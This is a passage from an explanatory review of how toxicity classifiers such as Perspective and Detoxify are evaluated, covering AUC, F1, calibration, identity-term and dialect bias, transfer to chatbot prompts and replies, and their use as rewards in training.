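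The 2025 studies use Jigsaw's labels more for evaluation than for the reward. Yu and colleagues trained a new classifier for the reward and kept the Jigsaw-trained one for the test, while Li and colleagues trained a reward model on ratings of prompts and replies. Commercial tools similarly use toxicity classifiers for evaluation and review. Amazon's SageMaker service offers a toxicity evaluation with Detoxify as a built-in detector and a default sample of 100 items. Desert Ant Labs, a small developer, trained a classifier partly on Civil Comments labels and describes it as "Triage, not verdict", a way to decide what a person should review.

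In other systems, a language model replaces the classifier. Arize, which sells tools for monitoring AI systems, has a toxicity evaluator that sends the text to a general-purpose model along with a written definition. The definition covers text that is hateful, demeaning, abusive or threatening, but not strong, respectful disagreement. Zhang and Ive's judge also used written criteria, but only to grade the model after training. These examples come from open research and product manuals, so they don't show what the largest developers reward when they train their own models.

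Under Arize's definition, the condolence with the swear word should not count as toxic, because it demeans nobody. The advice about tablets and wine would not count as toxic either, because the definition covers only hostility.

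## What tests on held-out comments show

Developers usually validate a toxicity classifier by setting aside some labelled comments before training, then comparing its scores on them with the raters' labels. Classifiers trained on Jigsaw's data do very well on this test. But the overall score omits a good deal about the classifier's errors, and the test is only as reliable as the labels.

### AUC, precision, recall and F1

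The simplest measure, the share of comments that a classifier labels correctly, is nearly useless here. In *Challenges in Detoxifying Language Models*, Welbl, Glaese and colleagues (2021) trained a classifier on the 2019 news comments, and it labelled 96.8% of a validation set correctly. Only about 8% of those comments are toxic, so a program that never flagged anything would be right about 92% of the time.

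Most papers therefore report the AUC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve). Borkan and colleagues explain it as the probability that a randomly chosen toxic comment gets a higher score than a randomly chosen harmless one. An AUC of 1 means that every pair is in the right order, and guessing would give 0.5. Suppose two toxic comments score 0.9 and 0.4, and two harmless ones score 0.6 and 0.1. Of the four pairs of a toxic and a harmless comment, only the pair scoring 0.4 and 0.6 is in the wrong order, so the AUC is 0.75.

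The AUC needs no threshold, but the other common measures do. Precision is the share of flagged comments that really are toxic. Recall is the share of toxic comments that the classifier flags. F1 combines the two and is high only if both are high:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

With a threshold of 0.5, the classifier in the example flags the comments scored 0.9 and 0.6. Its precision, recall and F1 are all 0.5. With a threshold of 0.3, it also flags the comment scored 0.4, which raises recall to 1, precision to 0.67 and F1 to 0.8. The AUC is 0.75 at both thresholds.

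### Published scores

Unitary publishes a score for each Detoxify model, next to the best score on the competition's leaderboard. Each competition used a different measure:

| Detoxify model | Measure | Detoxify | Best entry |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original (2018) | Average AUC over the six labels | 0.986 | 0.989 |
| Unbiased (2019) | Mix of overall AUC and bias measures | 0.937 | 0.947 |
| Multilingual (2020) | AUC for toxicity | 0.917 | 0.954 |

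The multilingual figure comes from the validation set, so it isn't strictly comparable with the leaderboard. The winning entries combined several models, while Detoxify uses one at a time. Model size matters little on this test. Unitary reports in its release notes that the small version of "original" scores 0.983 and the small version of "unbiased" scores 0.934.

Later work has come close to a perfect score on the 2018 test. In *Characterizing Large Language Model Geometry Helps Solve Toxicity Detection and Generation*, Balestriero, Cosentino and Shekkizhar (2024) computed 224 simple statistics from the inner workings of Meta's language model Llama 2 and fed them to a standard classifier, which reached an average AUC of 0.9988.

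Skolkovo Institute's *Toxicity Classification Model* describes another widely used open model, a RoBERTa classifier trained on about two million English comments from the merged Jigsaw sets. On the 2018 test set, it has an AUC of 0.98 but an F1 of only 0.76. *Concept-Based Explanations to Test for False Causal Relationships* (2023), which examines what such classifiers have learned, repeats both numbers.

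### How an AUC of 0.98 fits an F1 of 0.76

The AUC compares toxic and harmless comments in pairs, so it doesn't depend on how common each kind is. F1 counts errors in the test set's own mix, where harmless comments outnumber toxic ones by about nine to one. With that mix, even a small error rate on harmless comments produces many false positives.

The classifier from the earlier base-rate example, which catches 90% of toxic comments and wrongly flags 5% of the rest, fits both figures. If the scores of toxic and harmless comments follow two bell curves of equal width, those error rates correspond to an AUC of about 0.98. The remaining numbers depend on how common toxic comments are:

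| Share of texts that are toxic | Precision | F1 |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 95% | 0.92 |
| 9.6% (Wikipedia test comments) | 66% | 0.76 |
| 1% | 15% | 0.26 |
| 0.1% | 2% | 0.03 |

When 50% of 1,000 texts are toxic, the classifier flags 450 of the 500 toxic texts and 25 of the 500 harmless ones. The AUC is the same in every row because the classifier hasn't changed. The RoBERTa model's real error rates may differ from these, since other combinations would also give an F1 of 0.76, but the second row shows that its two scores are compatible.

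The rows near the bottom of the table apply to a support chatbot that is already polite. If one reply in a thousand is toxic, about 98% of the replies this classifier flags are not toxic.

AUC and F1 can rank models differently. *A benchmark for toxic comment classification on Civil Comments dataset* (2023) tested a range of models on the 2019 comments. The RoBERTa version with the best AUC, 0.982, had a recall of 0.88 but a precision of only 0.40, so six in ten of its flags were wrong. Its F1 was 0.55. A much simpler network had a lower AUC, 0.966, but a higher F1, 0.60, because it flagged fewer comments and more of its flags were correct. RoBERTa might well have scored higher on both measures with a different threshold. AUC is a poor guide for a developer who plans to use a filter unless it comes with error rates at the threshold the filter will use.

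### Identity terms

A held-out set also shares the quirks of the training data, so a classifier can score better on it by learning them. Dixon and colleagues found that early models trained on the Wikipedia comments gave unreasonably high scores to sentences such as "I am a gay man". The word "gay" appeared in 3% of the toxic comments but in only 0.5% of comments overall. If 9.6% of the training comments were toxic, as in the test sample, about 58% of those containing "gay" were toxic (0.096 × 3 / 0.5). For "atheist", which was no more common in toxic comments than elsewhere, the same calculation gives about 9%.

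A model that treats "gay" as a sign of toxicity will therefore be right more often than not on held-out Wikipedia comments that contain the word. It will wrongly flag nearly everyone who uses the word to describe themselves, but a test set drawn from the same talk pages includes few such people.

Dixon and colleagues built a second test to expose the problem. They wrote sentence templates, half of them toxic, and filled them with about 50 identity terms to produce 77,000 examples. "I am a … person, ask me anything" should score low for every term, and "I hate all …" should score high. They then measured how far each term's false positive rate was from the overall rate.

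To reduce the bias, they added 4,620 harmless passages from Wikipedia articles. The passages contained the affected terms and were matched by length because toxic comments tend to be short. This reduced the total gap in false positive rates by about 29%. Adding the same number of random passages didn't reduce it at all, so the improvement came from the choice of passages, not the extra data. The average AUC on the ordinary held-out comments was 0.960 before the change and 0.959 after it, so someone looking only at that score would have missed both the bias and its reduction.

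### Three AUCs for each group

Dixon and colleagues also proposed the pinned AUC, a bias measure that doesn't need a threshold. It pools comments about one group with an equal number drawn from the whole dataset. *Limitations of Pinned AUC for Measuring Unintended Bias* (2019) pointed out that the result changes with the proportion of toxic comments, even when the bias stays the same. That proportion varies a lot between groups in real comments.

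Borkan and colleagues replaced it with three separate AUCs. They call the comments that mention a particular identity the "subgroup" and everything else the "background". One AUC uses only comments from the subgroup, and the other two compare harmless comments from one with toxic comments from the other. "Positive" means toxic. Suppose a classifier gives these scores, with gay people as the subgroup:

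| Measure | Harmless comments | Toxic comments | AUC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Subgroup AUC | Subgroup: 0.30, 0.60 | Subgroup: 0.70, 0.90 | 1.00 |
| Background positive, subgroup negative (BPSN) | Subgroup: 0.30, 0.60 | Background: 0.50, 0.80 | 0.75 |
| Background negative, subgroup positive (BNSP) | Background: 0.05, 0.20 | Subgroup: 0.70, 0.90 | 1.00 |

The classifier separates harmless from toxic comments about gay people perfectly, but it scores all of them too high. One of the harmless comments scores 0.60, while a toxic comment about something else scores 0.50. Any threshold low enough to catch that toxic comment will also remove the harmless one. A low BPSN AUC therefore suggests that the classifier will produce false positives on harmless comments about the group.

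A low BNSP AUC suggests false negatives. If the classifier scored a coded insult 0.10 instead of 0.70, the BNSP AUC would fall to 0.75, because the insult would rank below a harmless background comment that scores 0.20. A low subgroup AUC means that the classifier has trouble telling harmless comments from toxic ones within the group. If the harmless comment at 0.60 had scored 0.75, above the toxic one at 0.70, the subgroup AUC would be 0.75.

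Borkan and colleagues applied these measures to the first and sixth versions of Perspective's toxicity model. On the template sentences, the first version had a BPSN AUC of 0.43 for "homosexual", worse than guessing. This means that a harmless sentence with that word usually outscored a toxic sentence with some other identity term. The subgroup AUC for the same word was 0.98. By the sixth version, after Jigsaw had applied the remedy described above, the BPSN AUC had risen to 0.91 for "homosexual" and from 0.57 to 0.84 for "gay".

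Values were lower on real comments than on the templates, and lowest for the groups that people often attack online. The remedy helped most with comments of under 100 characters, where the bias had been strongest, and made much less difference across comments of all lengths. Chatbot replies usually run well past 100 characters, so the large gains on the templates may not carry over to them.

### Shifts that matter for a reward

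The three AUCs reflect a bias only if it makes a harmless comment score higher than a toxic one. Borkan and colleagues therefore added the average equality gap, which measures smaller shifts in scores. For harmless comments, it is the probability that a comment from the subgroup scores higher than one from the background, minus one half. It is 0 if neither group tends to score higher, and 0.5 if the subgroup's comments always do.

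The sixth version was barely better than the first on this measure. The gap for "gay" was 0.48 in the first version and 0.47 in the sixth, so a harmless sentence with that word still scored as more toxic than a harmless sentence with another term in about 97% of pairs. The gap for "homosexual" fell only from 0.50 to 0.45.

A shift like that may not affect a filter with a high threshold, but GRPO would magnify it, as it did with the four harmless replies. Suppose someone tells a chatbot that they have just come out to their parents. If the classifier gives slightly higher toxicity scores to kind replies containing the word "gay" than to other kind replies, training will favour replies without the word. A developer who wants to use a classifier as a reward should check the equality gap first, although competition scores and most model descriptions leave it out.

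### The 2019 competition score

Jigsaw's second competition folded the three AUCs into a single number. *MAFIA* (2024), which uses the competition data to test a way of making language models less biased, gives the formula:

Score = 0.25 × overall AUC + 0.25 × M(subgroup) + 0.25 × M(BPSN) + 0.25 × M(BNSP)

M is a power mean, a kind of average, of the identity groups' AUCs. It raises each group's AUC to the power −5, averages the results, and raises that average to the power −1/5. This pulls the result towards the lowest AUC. For two groups with AUCs of 0.95 and 0.75, the ordinary average is 0.85 and the power mean is 0.82. Entrants therefore gained more by improving their model's AUC on its worst group.

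The formula is why Detoxify's "unbiased" model seems to do worse than "original". The best RoBERTa model in the Civil Comments benchmark had an overall AUC of 0.982, but its power means were 0.881 for subgroup AUC, 0.901 for BPSN and 0.960 for BNSP. Its competition score would be 0.931, close to the "unbiased" model's 0.937. A model can therefore score in that range with an excellent overall AUC but clearly weaker results on comments about particular groups.

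Unitary lists nine identities with enough test comments to count towards the score, including "psychiatric or mental illness". The test therefore covers, at least to some extent, how the classifiers treat news comments that mention such illness. Researchers still use all three AUCs. *Preserving Fairness and Safety in Quantized LLMs Through Critical Weight Protection* (2026) applies them to language models whose weights have been compressed to save memory.

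### Disagreement and wrong labels

All of these measures treat the labels as correct, and Borkan and colleagues state that their method assumes reliable labels. But the Wikipedia raters agreed only modestly, with an alpha of 0.45 on personal attacks. Welbl and colleagues found similar agreement, an alpha of 0.49, when 49 raters used a lightly adapted version of Perspective's instructions to judge text written by a language model.

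Disagreement among raters has little effect on the label of a plainly abusive comment, but it can decide the label of a borderline one. Suppose 60% of all raters would call a comment toxic. A majority of three randomly chosen raters would call it non-toxic about 35% of the time. With ten raters, a majority would call it non-toxic about 17% of the time, and the vote would be tied another 20% of the time. Many of the 2019 comments had fewer than ten raters, so some of a classifier's apparent errors on them are due to which raters happened to be chosen.

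More raters would reduce that kind of chance, but not the effect of who the raters are. In an experiment with three rater pools, Jigsaw found that raters' identity affected their labels. In their history of Perspective, Hartmann, Tonneau and colleagues cite Sap and colleagues (2022) and Davani and colleagues (2023), and conclude that raters' demographics, beliefs and instructions all shape what counts as toxic in edge cases. Jigsaw didn't document who its raters were, so outsiders can measure a bias in Perspective's scores, such as the one against some dialects, but can't tell whether it comes from the raters, the instructions or the choice of comments. Welbl and colleagues suggest that groups with a history of unequal treatment may tolerate offensive speech more readily. They also say that ratings can differ on sarcasm and political discontent.

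Some labels are wrong. Balestriero and colleagues looked at Wikipedia comments that their model classified as toxic but that had been given none of the six labels, and found several that were clearly abusive. When a classifier flags such a comment in a test set, the result counts as a false positive, so true precision may be somewhat higher than the published figures. They don't give an error rate for the labels, so the difference can't be estimated from their findings.

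Two good classifiers can also disagree. *Whispering Experts* (2024) replaced Perspective with a RoBERTa classifier that had an AUC of 0.98. It reports a Cohen's kappa of 0.66 between the two, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance, and calls this high. But if each classifier flagged 10% of the texts, a kappa of 0.66 would mean that the other would not flag about three in ten of the texts that one flagged. Developers who replace Perspective at the end of 2026 should expect such differences even from a model with an excellent AUC.

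### What agreement with the labels can establish

Held-out comments are labelled under the same instructions as the training comments. Hartmann and colleagues argue that a high score on such a test therefore shows that the classifier reproduces the labelling scheme, but does not support the scheme's idea of toxicity. If the test set comes from elsewhere and is labelled for, say, hate speech, the result shows how closely toxicity scores track hate speech. Neither test establishes construct validity, which means that the score measures what its users say it measures.

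The argument comes from the social sciences, where researchers split measurement into two steps. The first turns a broad and contested notion, such as harmful speech, into an explicit definition. The second turns the definition into an instrument, here the rating instructions, the comments and the model. A held-out test checks the model, the last part of the second step. The model would score just as well if the definition were bad, provided the raters had followed the instructions consistently.

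Suppose a rater labels the two replies to the grieving person, marking the condolence with the swear word as toxic and the advice about tablets and wine as not toxic. A classifier that scores the condolence higher has an AUC of 1 on this pair. If a doctor instead labels the advice as dangerous and the condolence as safe, the same scores give an AUC of 0.

In their survey, Hartmann and colleagues count 83 papers that evaluate Perspective as a system and 61 that use it to evaluate language models. They object most strongly to papers that report findings on political incivility or language model safety but measure them with the toxicity score, without mentioning that the score measures something different. The same objection applies to developers who call a reward for low toxicity a "safety reward".

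One reply to this criticism is that people do recognise toxicity in the texts that score high. Welbl and colleagues found that language models with lower Perspective scores also got lower toxicity ratings from people, with only small departures from that order. This is evidence that the scores aren't arbitrary, but the raters worked from Perspective's instructions, so it is again evidence of agreement with the scheme. Jigsaw's later competition on the severity of toxic comments also measured agreement, ranking entries by "Average Agreement with Annotators".

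Hartmann and colleagues wrote a position paper and ran no new accuracy tests. They acknowledge that Perspective's faults are well known partly because Jigsaw published so much about it, and that its closed competitors may be no better. Their criticism is weakest when the classifier is used for what it was designed to do. A newspaper that wants to hide comments its readers would find rude has good reason to trust a classifier that predicts what raters find rude. That reason doesn't apply to someone who wants to know whether a reply is safe, because the raters weren't asked to judge safety.

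### What a score of 0.8 means

A classifier is calibrated if its scores can be read as probabilities, so that about 80% of the texts scoring 0.8 are toxic. The AUC doesn't measure calibration. Halving every score would leave all the pairs in the same order and the AUC unchanged, but a text that scored 0.8 would now score 0.4.

Researchers disagree about whether Perspective's scores are calibrated. Welbl and colleagues write that the scores are calibrated and reflect the probability that a text is toxic. Hartmann and colleagues deny this because Jigsaw normalises the scores on a set in which half the texts are toxic.

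The two descriptions are compatible up to a point. A score could be a correct probability for a collection with an even split and be far too high for any other. If the settings differ only in how common toxic texts are, Bayes' rule converts one into the other:

true odds = s / (1 − s) × b / (1 − b)

Here s is the score and b is the base rate. The odds are the probability of "toxic" divided by the probability of "not toxic". For three base rates this gives:

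| Score | Even split | 9.6% toxic | 1% toxic |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 50% | 10% | 1% |
| 0.8 | 80% | 30% | 4% |
| 0.99 | 99% | 91% | 50% |
| 0.999 | 99.9% | 99% | 91% |

The difference affects the choice of threshold for a filter. If Welbl and colleagues' reading is right, a developer who wants to block only texts that are at least 80% likely to be toxic can set the threshold to 0.8. If Hartmann and colleagues' reading is right, the developer would need a threshold of about 0.9975 where 1% of texts are toxic, and a threshold of 0.8 would block many texts with only a 4% chance of being toxic. A filter doesn't need calibrated scores, since it uses only their order, so a developer can instead label a sample of texts from the real setting and pick the threshold that gives acceptable errors.

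Miscalibration affects a reward more, because a reward uses the distances between scores. If the scores are calibrated, the average of 1 minus toxicity is the expected share of non-toxic replies, and a developer can sensibly weigh it against empathy. If the scores instead assume an even split of toxic and non-toxic replies when only 1% are toxic, the distances are badly distorted. Lowering a reply's score from 0.8 to 0.5 raises the reward by 0.3 but reduces the probability of toxicity by only 3 percentage points. Lowering it from 0.999 to 0.99 raises the reward by only 0.009 but reduces that probability by 41 points. The policy would get most of its reward for changing replies that were almost certainly non-toxic already.

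Hartmann and colleagues' case is better documented because they cite Jigsaw's technical documentation for the even split, but that documentation dates from 2017 and Jigsaw has retrained the model since. Welbl and colleagues found that human raters were more likely to call a text toxic when its score was higher, but this trend alone doesn't show that the scores are calibrated.

They agree that the score measures how likely a text is to be toxic, not how severe the toxicity is. A mild swear word that almost every rater would mark as toxic can score 0.99, while a veiled threat that is harder to classify can score 0.6. If the reward is 1 minus the toxicity score, the policy receives 0.01 for the swear word and 0.4 for the threat.

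## What tests on other kinds of text show

Toxicity classifiers were trained on web comments, but developers also apply them to chatbot prompts, chatbot replies and languages that are rare in the training data. Transfer, meaning how well a classifier keeps its accuracy on new kinds of text, varies widely. Perspective performed fairly well on random tweets, but at its recommended threshold it caught fewer than 3% of the toxic prompts that users sent to one public chatbot.

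### Why accuracy drops

Swear words, like the identity terms in the Wikipedia comments, can be a cue that is reliable only in the training data. Suppose 80% of the training comments with a swear word are toxic. A model that labels every comment with a swear word as toxic will label 80% of them correctly. If only 2% of the messages with a swear word in a chat between close friends are toxic, the same rule will mislabel 98% of them.

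Other things besides the meaning of a swear word can change between kinds of text. An insult that never appeared in the training data may have no effect on the score. A chatbot reply can run to several paragraphs and contain only one dangerous sentence. Lin, Wang and colleagues note in *ToxicChat* (2023) that social media users typically post their views, while chatbot users ask questions and give instructions. A request for help with harassing someone can therefore be friendly in tone. If toxic text is rarer, precision falls even when the classifier ranks texts as well as before. The harm may also have nothing to do with rudeness, as with the advice about tablets and wine.

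These changes call for different remedies. If the classifier still ranks texts correctly, a developer only needs a new threshold. If it doesn't recognise the vocabulary, it needs new training data. If the harm isn't rudeness at all, the developer needs a classifier for that harm, because changing the threshold or training on more comments won't help. A developer can't tell which of these problems has occurred from a single F1 score in a new setting.

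### Tweets

Tweets are an easy test, since they are short and informal like the training comments. *The Structure of Toxic Conversations on Twitter* (2021) tested Perspective on randomly selected tweets labelled by paid workers, and used some of the labels to choose a threshold. On the test tweets, Perspective had an F1 of 0.63 and an AUC of 0.86, which means that it scored the harmless tweet higher in about 14% of pairs of one toxic and one harmless tweet. The equivalent figure for the best-known open models on Wikipedia comments is about 2%. The workers used Perspective's own definition of toxicity, so a change of definition can't explain the gap, though noisy labels may explain part of it.

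Different classifiers also give tweets similar scores. *The Content Moderator's Dilemma* (2024) reports a correlation of 0.85 between Perspective and Detoxify, and 0.72 between Perspective and OpenAI's moderation service. The agreement with Detoxify is weak evidence of accuracy, because both tools were trained on Jigsaw's labels and probably share many errors.

Results get much worse when the concept being measured changes along with the kind of text. Gervais, Dye and Chin (2025) compared Perspective's scores for congressional tweets with human coding of political incivility. According to Hartmann and colleagues, the highest F1 at any threshold was 0.33. A program that flags every tweet gets an F1 of 2p / (1 + p), where p is the share of tweets that are uncivil, so it would also score 0.33 if p were 20%.

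*From Toxicity in Online Comments to Incivility in American News* (2021) found a similar result for television news. Perspective couldn't reliably tell apart three programmes that people rated as clearly different in civility. Its scores were especially noisy for speech that people judged civil or borderline. Most chatbot replies fall in that range, and GRPO would magnify this kind of noise when all the replies in a group are polite.

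### Prompts typed into a chatbot

Lin and colleagues collected 10,166 prompts that people had typed into a public demonstration of Vicuna, an early open chatbot, in March and April 2023. Four of the researchers labelled the prompts and found about 7% toxic. At the recommended threshold of 0.7, Perspective flagged only 2.7% of the toxic prompts, though 91% of the prompts it flagged were toxic. Its F1 score was 0.05, whereas flagging every prompt would have scored at least 0.13. OpenAI's moderation service flagged 11.7% of the toxic prompts.

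To find out how much the training data mattered, the researchers trained the same small RoBERTa model on several datasets and tested each version on the chatbot prompts:

| Training data | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jigsaw comments | 57% | 19% | 0.28 |
| RealToxicityPrompts | 37% | 68% | 0.48 |
| ConvAbuse, abuse in conversations with AI systems | 60% | 47% | 0.52 |
| Six earlier datasets combined | 50% | 37% | 0.43 |
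| Chatbot prompts from the same collection | 76% | 69% | 0.72 |

Combining the six datasets gave a worse result than using ConvAbuse alone, so more text from other settings wasn't a substitute for text from the right setting. The Jigsaw-trained model and the model trained on chatbot prompts differed most on jailbreaks, which are prompts that try to trick a chatbot into ignoring its rules. The Jigsaw-trained model caught 5% of them, and the other model caught 84%.

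Perspective's ranking was much more reliable than its threshold. To save work, the researchers treated any prompt that scored below about 0.04 as harmless without reading it. This cut-off removed 4,668 of the first 7,599 prompts, and in the trial data it would have missed only 1 of 48 toxic prompts. Nearly all the toxic prompts were therefore in roughly the top 40% of scores. The same cut-off would work very badly as a filter, since about four in five of the prompts it blocked would be harmless. The researchers estimated the miss rate from one small trial, so the true rate could be several times higher.

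These results describe the services as they were in 2023. They also cover what users wrote, whereas a reward scores the chatbot's replies.

### Replies in conversations

More recently, *Optimus* (Cheruvu, Kanchi and colleagues, 2026) compared classifiers on whole exchanges, with the aim of keeping toxic ones out of the data that developers use to fine-tune chatbots. One test set had 12,000 offensive exchanges, and another had 2,200 whose toxicity is harder to see without the context. The researchers matched each set with an equal number of harmless exchanges from PersonaChat, a collection of small talk between paid workers playing assigned characters.

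With a threshold of 0.5, Perspective's precision was above 99% on both sets, but its recall was only 52% on the offensive exchanges and 56% on the harder ones. OpenAI's service had a recall of 55% and 64%. The researchers also showed each exchange to Llama 2 Chat, an open language model with safety training, and asked whether it would be safe to write the next turn, counting "no" as a toxic verdict. The best versions reached a recall of 86% and 83%, with precision still around 97%.

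PersonaChat small talk inflates every classifier's precision, because it is about the easiest text to recognize as harmless. Even so, Perspective wrongly flagged 0.39% of it in the offensive test. If one exchange in a thousand were toxic and Perspective's false-positive and false-negative rates stayed the same, only about 12% of its flags would be correct.

Recall on the harder set depended heavily on the kind of harm:

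| What the reply does | Perspective | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Agrees with a toxic message | 84% | 70% |
| Expresses a biased opinion about a person or group | 51% | 84% |
| Fails to recognise the user's emotional state, such as thoughts of self-harm | 20% | 37% |

Perspective's 84% seems surprisingly high, since a reply such as "I agree" contains nothing toxic. If Perspective received the whole exchange, as Llama did, the 84% may reflect the users' toxic messages, and Perspective would probably also flag a calm reply that objects to such a message. The test can't rule this out because none of its harmless exchanges included a reply of that kind. The 20% matters most for a chatbot that talks to people in distress, because Perspective missed four out of five replies that overlooked the person's state of mind.

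Cheruvu and colleagues then tested how the missed exchanges affect a chatbot. They fine-tuned a Llama 2 model on 22,000 exchanges, a tenth of them from the harder toxic set. The chatbot gave toxic replies to 59.6% of toxic test messages, compared with 13.1% for a chatbot fine-tuned on no toxic exchanges. Filtering the data with Perspective before fine-tuning reduced the rate only to 51.7%. Filtering with Llama caught most of the toxic exchanges but still left the rate at 44.1%, so a few hundred missed examples were apparently enough to cause much of the toxicity. The classifier that graded the replies favoured precision over recall, so the true rates are probably higher.

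Detoxify had a low recall on conversations too. Gil-Martín, Luna-Jiménez and colleagues (2024), in *A dataset of synthetic art dialogues with ChatGPT*, generated 13,870 conversations between a museum visitor and an expert chatbot, and asked ChatGPT to make the visitor rude in half of them. Detoxify flagged 763 of the 6,927 visitors who were meant to be rude, or 11%. Azure Content Moderator, a Microsoft service, flagged 2,514, or 36%. Azure also flagged 768 of the 6,943 polite visitors, against 29 for Detoxify. (The published comparison gives Detoxify a precision of 0.11 and a recall of 0.96, but the published counts imply the reverse.)

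These recall figures are probably too low, because the labels record what the researchers asked for, and ChatGPT's safeguards often made its rude visitors mild. The expert's side is more informative, because the researchers instructed the expert to avoid any offensiveness in every dialogue. Azure still flagged the expert in 31% of the dialogues, and Detoxify did so in 3%. Gil-Martín and colleagues traced many of these false positives to artwork titles containing words that look offensive out of context, and to experts repeating a visitor's words. A support chatbot that repeats a user's words could be wrongly flagged for the same reason.

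### Harmful advice in mild words

Rudeness barely helps in spotting bad advice. *LifeTox* (2023) is a dataset of 87,510 questions and answers from two Reddit forums, LifeProTips, which accepts only ethical advice, and UnethicalLifeProTips, which accepts only unethical advice. Answers from the first count as safe and answers from the second as unsafe. In one unsafe example, a tenant asks how to stop a landlord from walking in unannounced. The answer suggests putting a fragile antique by the door for her to break, then claiming that it held a relative's ashes.

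Profanity is nearly as common in the safe class (10.3%) as in the unsafe one (13.9%), so a classifier that relies on it can't separate the two well. Perspective's F1 for unsafe advice was 0.09. If at least half of its flags were right, it caught about 5% of the unsafe answers. OpenAI's service had an F1 of 0.001.

A RoBERTa model trained on this dataset reached an F1 of 0.97, averaged over the safe and unsafe classes, but it may partly have learned to tell the two forums apart. Unsafe answers average 36 words and safe ones 56, and the questions also differ in length. On safety tests built from chatbot answers to provocative questions, the model's F1 fell to between 0.56 and 0.69, while Perspective scored between 0.21 and 0.34. The model trained on the relevant kind of harm kept a large advantage over Perspective in new settings, but it was still much less accurate there than on its own dataset.

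The labels also measure whether advice is ethical, not whether it is dangerous. Tricking a landlord, for example, is dishonest but unlikely to injure anyone. The dataset is good evidence that toxicity scores miss harm in mild language, but weaker evidence about medical or psychological harm.

### Dialects, languages and countries

Classifiers can also be less accurate for some speakers of a language they are meant to cover. Hartmann and colleagues report that Perspective flags African-American English disproportionately often, and they cite Sap and colleagues (2019) and Xu and colleagues (2021) for the same pattern in academic classifiers. The survey *Handling Bias in Toxic Speech Detection* (2022) reports Kim and colleagues' finding that text from Black men was significantly more likely to be labeled "hateful". Hartmann and colleagues suspect that the classifiers react to features of the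 dialect itself. A language model trained on such scores could learn to avoid the dialect.

German is the clearest case of a gap between languages, because *Toxic Bias* (Nogara, Pierri and colleagues, 2023) compared texts with the same meaning. It scored more than a million German tweets about COVID-19 vaccines, then scored machine translations of them into English. The median toxicity was 0.132 in German and 0.012 in English. In a sample of 10,000 tweets, a filter with a threshold of 0.7 would have removed ten times more German originals than translations.

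The gap does not seem to come from machine translation softening insults. Italian tweets scored about the same before and after translation into English, and the researchers report that translating Italian tweets into German produced the same kind of gap. German summaries of Wikipedia articles, which hardly anyone would call toxic, also scored higher than English ones.

The cause remains unknown. Nogara and colleagues ruled out umlauts and found no particular words responsible. They also found that a handful of exact scores recurred often, with the ten most common making up more than 10% of all scores for tweets from German-speaking countries. This looks more like a fault in the model than a measure of the text's toxicity. It also suggests that the error varies from text to text. If so, it wouldn't cancel out within a GRPO group, and some German replies would gain or lose reward for no visible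 reason.

Classifiers can also score toxic text too low when they don't recognize a word. In *Detecting Cross-Geographic Biases in Toxicity Modeling on Social Media*, Ghosh, Jurgens and colleagues (2021) gave Perspective pairs of sentences that differed in a word or phrase. The same short sentence scored 0.10 with a common Hindi insult and 0.97 with its English equivalent. Another sentence scored 0.18 with "presstitutes", an Indian slur for journalists, and 0.71 with "prostitutes in the press". Harmless words could also raise the score. "You are a Tamilian!" scored 0.74, while "You are a Californian!" scored 0.17.

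The researchers also searched 73 million tweets from seven countries for words that were unusually common in tweets with high toxicity scores, and put these words into 33 template sentences. Words such as "muslim" and "feminist" raised the scores of sentences that would otherwise have had middling scores. Raters in India found this group of words no more offensive than words that barely changed the scores, which supports calling the effect a bias. Raters in Nigeria, however, found the corresponding group more offensive than the researchers had expected, which shows that an outsider's list of harmless words can also be wrong.

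Jigsaw has since retrained Perspective, so these scores may have changed. According to Hartmann and colleagues, when Pozzobon and colleagues (2023) rescored RealToxicityPrompts with a later version of Perspective, 49% fewer prompts exceeded the toxicity threshold.

### Explicit abuse and rival classifiers

A classifier can perform poorly in a new setting and still be the best tool available. *HateDay* (Tonneau, Liu and colleagues, 2024) randomly sampled 240,000 tweets from a single day, 21 September 2022, covering eight languages and four English-speaking countries. Three annotators labelled each tweet as hateful, offensive or neutral. The study compared Perspective, two small general-purpose language models, and the most downloaded open hate speech classifiers for each language. It used Perspective's identity attack score, which is closer to hate speech than the toxicity score is.

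In every language except German, Perspective did better on these tweets than that language's best open classifier, even though Jigsaw had originally developed it to detect toxicity, not hate speech. Its results were more than twice as good in French and Spanish, and half a percentage point worse in German.

The absolute results were still very low. Perspective's average precision, which summarises precision across all levels of recall, was 10% on the random English tweets, compared with 59% on academic hate speech datasets. Much of that drop comes from the base rate, because only 0.7% of the tweets were hateful on average. Guessing would score 0.7%, so Perspective was far better than chance.

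Counting only hateful tweets as correct lowered the results further. On average, about a third of the 50 highest-scoring tweets in each sample were offensive but not hateful, and many of these would be toxic by Jigsaw's definition.

The classifiers transfer best to explicit abuse. On HateCheck, a set of test cases that probe known weaknesses of hate speech classifiers, Perspective's average precision in English was 95%. Precision was also high in the tests on conversations, at 91% for Perspective on the Vicuna prompts and 96% for Detoxify on the museum visitors. In those settings a high score usually meant that the text was abusive, but a low score was much less informative because most of the harmful texts also scored low.

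Classifiers trained on local data can perform much better than general tools. On tweets from Nigeria, the best open classifier had an average precision of 31%, compared with 9% for Perspective.

### Text without its context

Perspective and Detoxify give the same words the same score whoever writes them and whatever came before. This produces false positives when someone mentions abusive language without using it to abuse anyone. Tonneau and colleagues read the neutral tweets with the highest scores and found many of this kind, including one that asked whether a political scientist had really called Ukrainians "subhumans". Counterspeech often has to repeat hateful remarks to answer them, and Hartmann and colleagues cite research by Gligorić and colleagues (2024) in which classifiers labelled it hateful. They also report that classifiers too often flag reclaimed slurs, which members of a group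 use for themselves.

Missing context causes false negatives as well. One answer in *LifeTox* explains that the staff at Walmart would copy any key for a customer. The answer seems harmless by itself, but the question asked how to copy a key marked "do not duplicate". No classifier could judge the answer correctly without the question. Among the high-scoring neutral tweets, Tonneau and colleagues found many replies that may have been hateful, but the human annotators also couldn't tell without seeing the tweets being replied to.

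The evidence that giving the classifier the whole conversation helps is mixed. Jigsaw's own experiment with preceding comments produced no clear improvement. When Lin and colleagues added the chatbot's reply to each prompt, the F1 of their best model went from 0.721 to 0.726, well within the noise. Adding the prompt to each reply would be a better test for a reward, because a prompt can completely change the meaning of a reply, while a reply adds little to what a toxic prompt already reveals.

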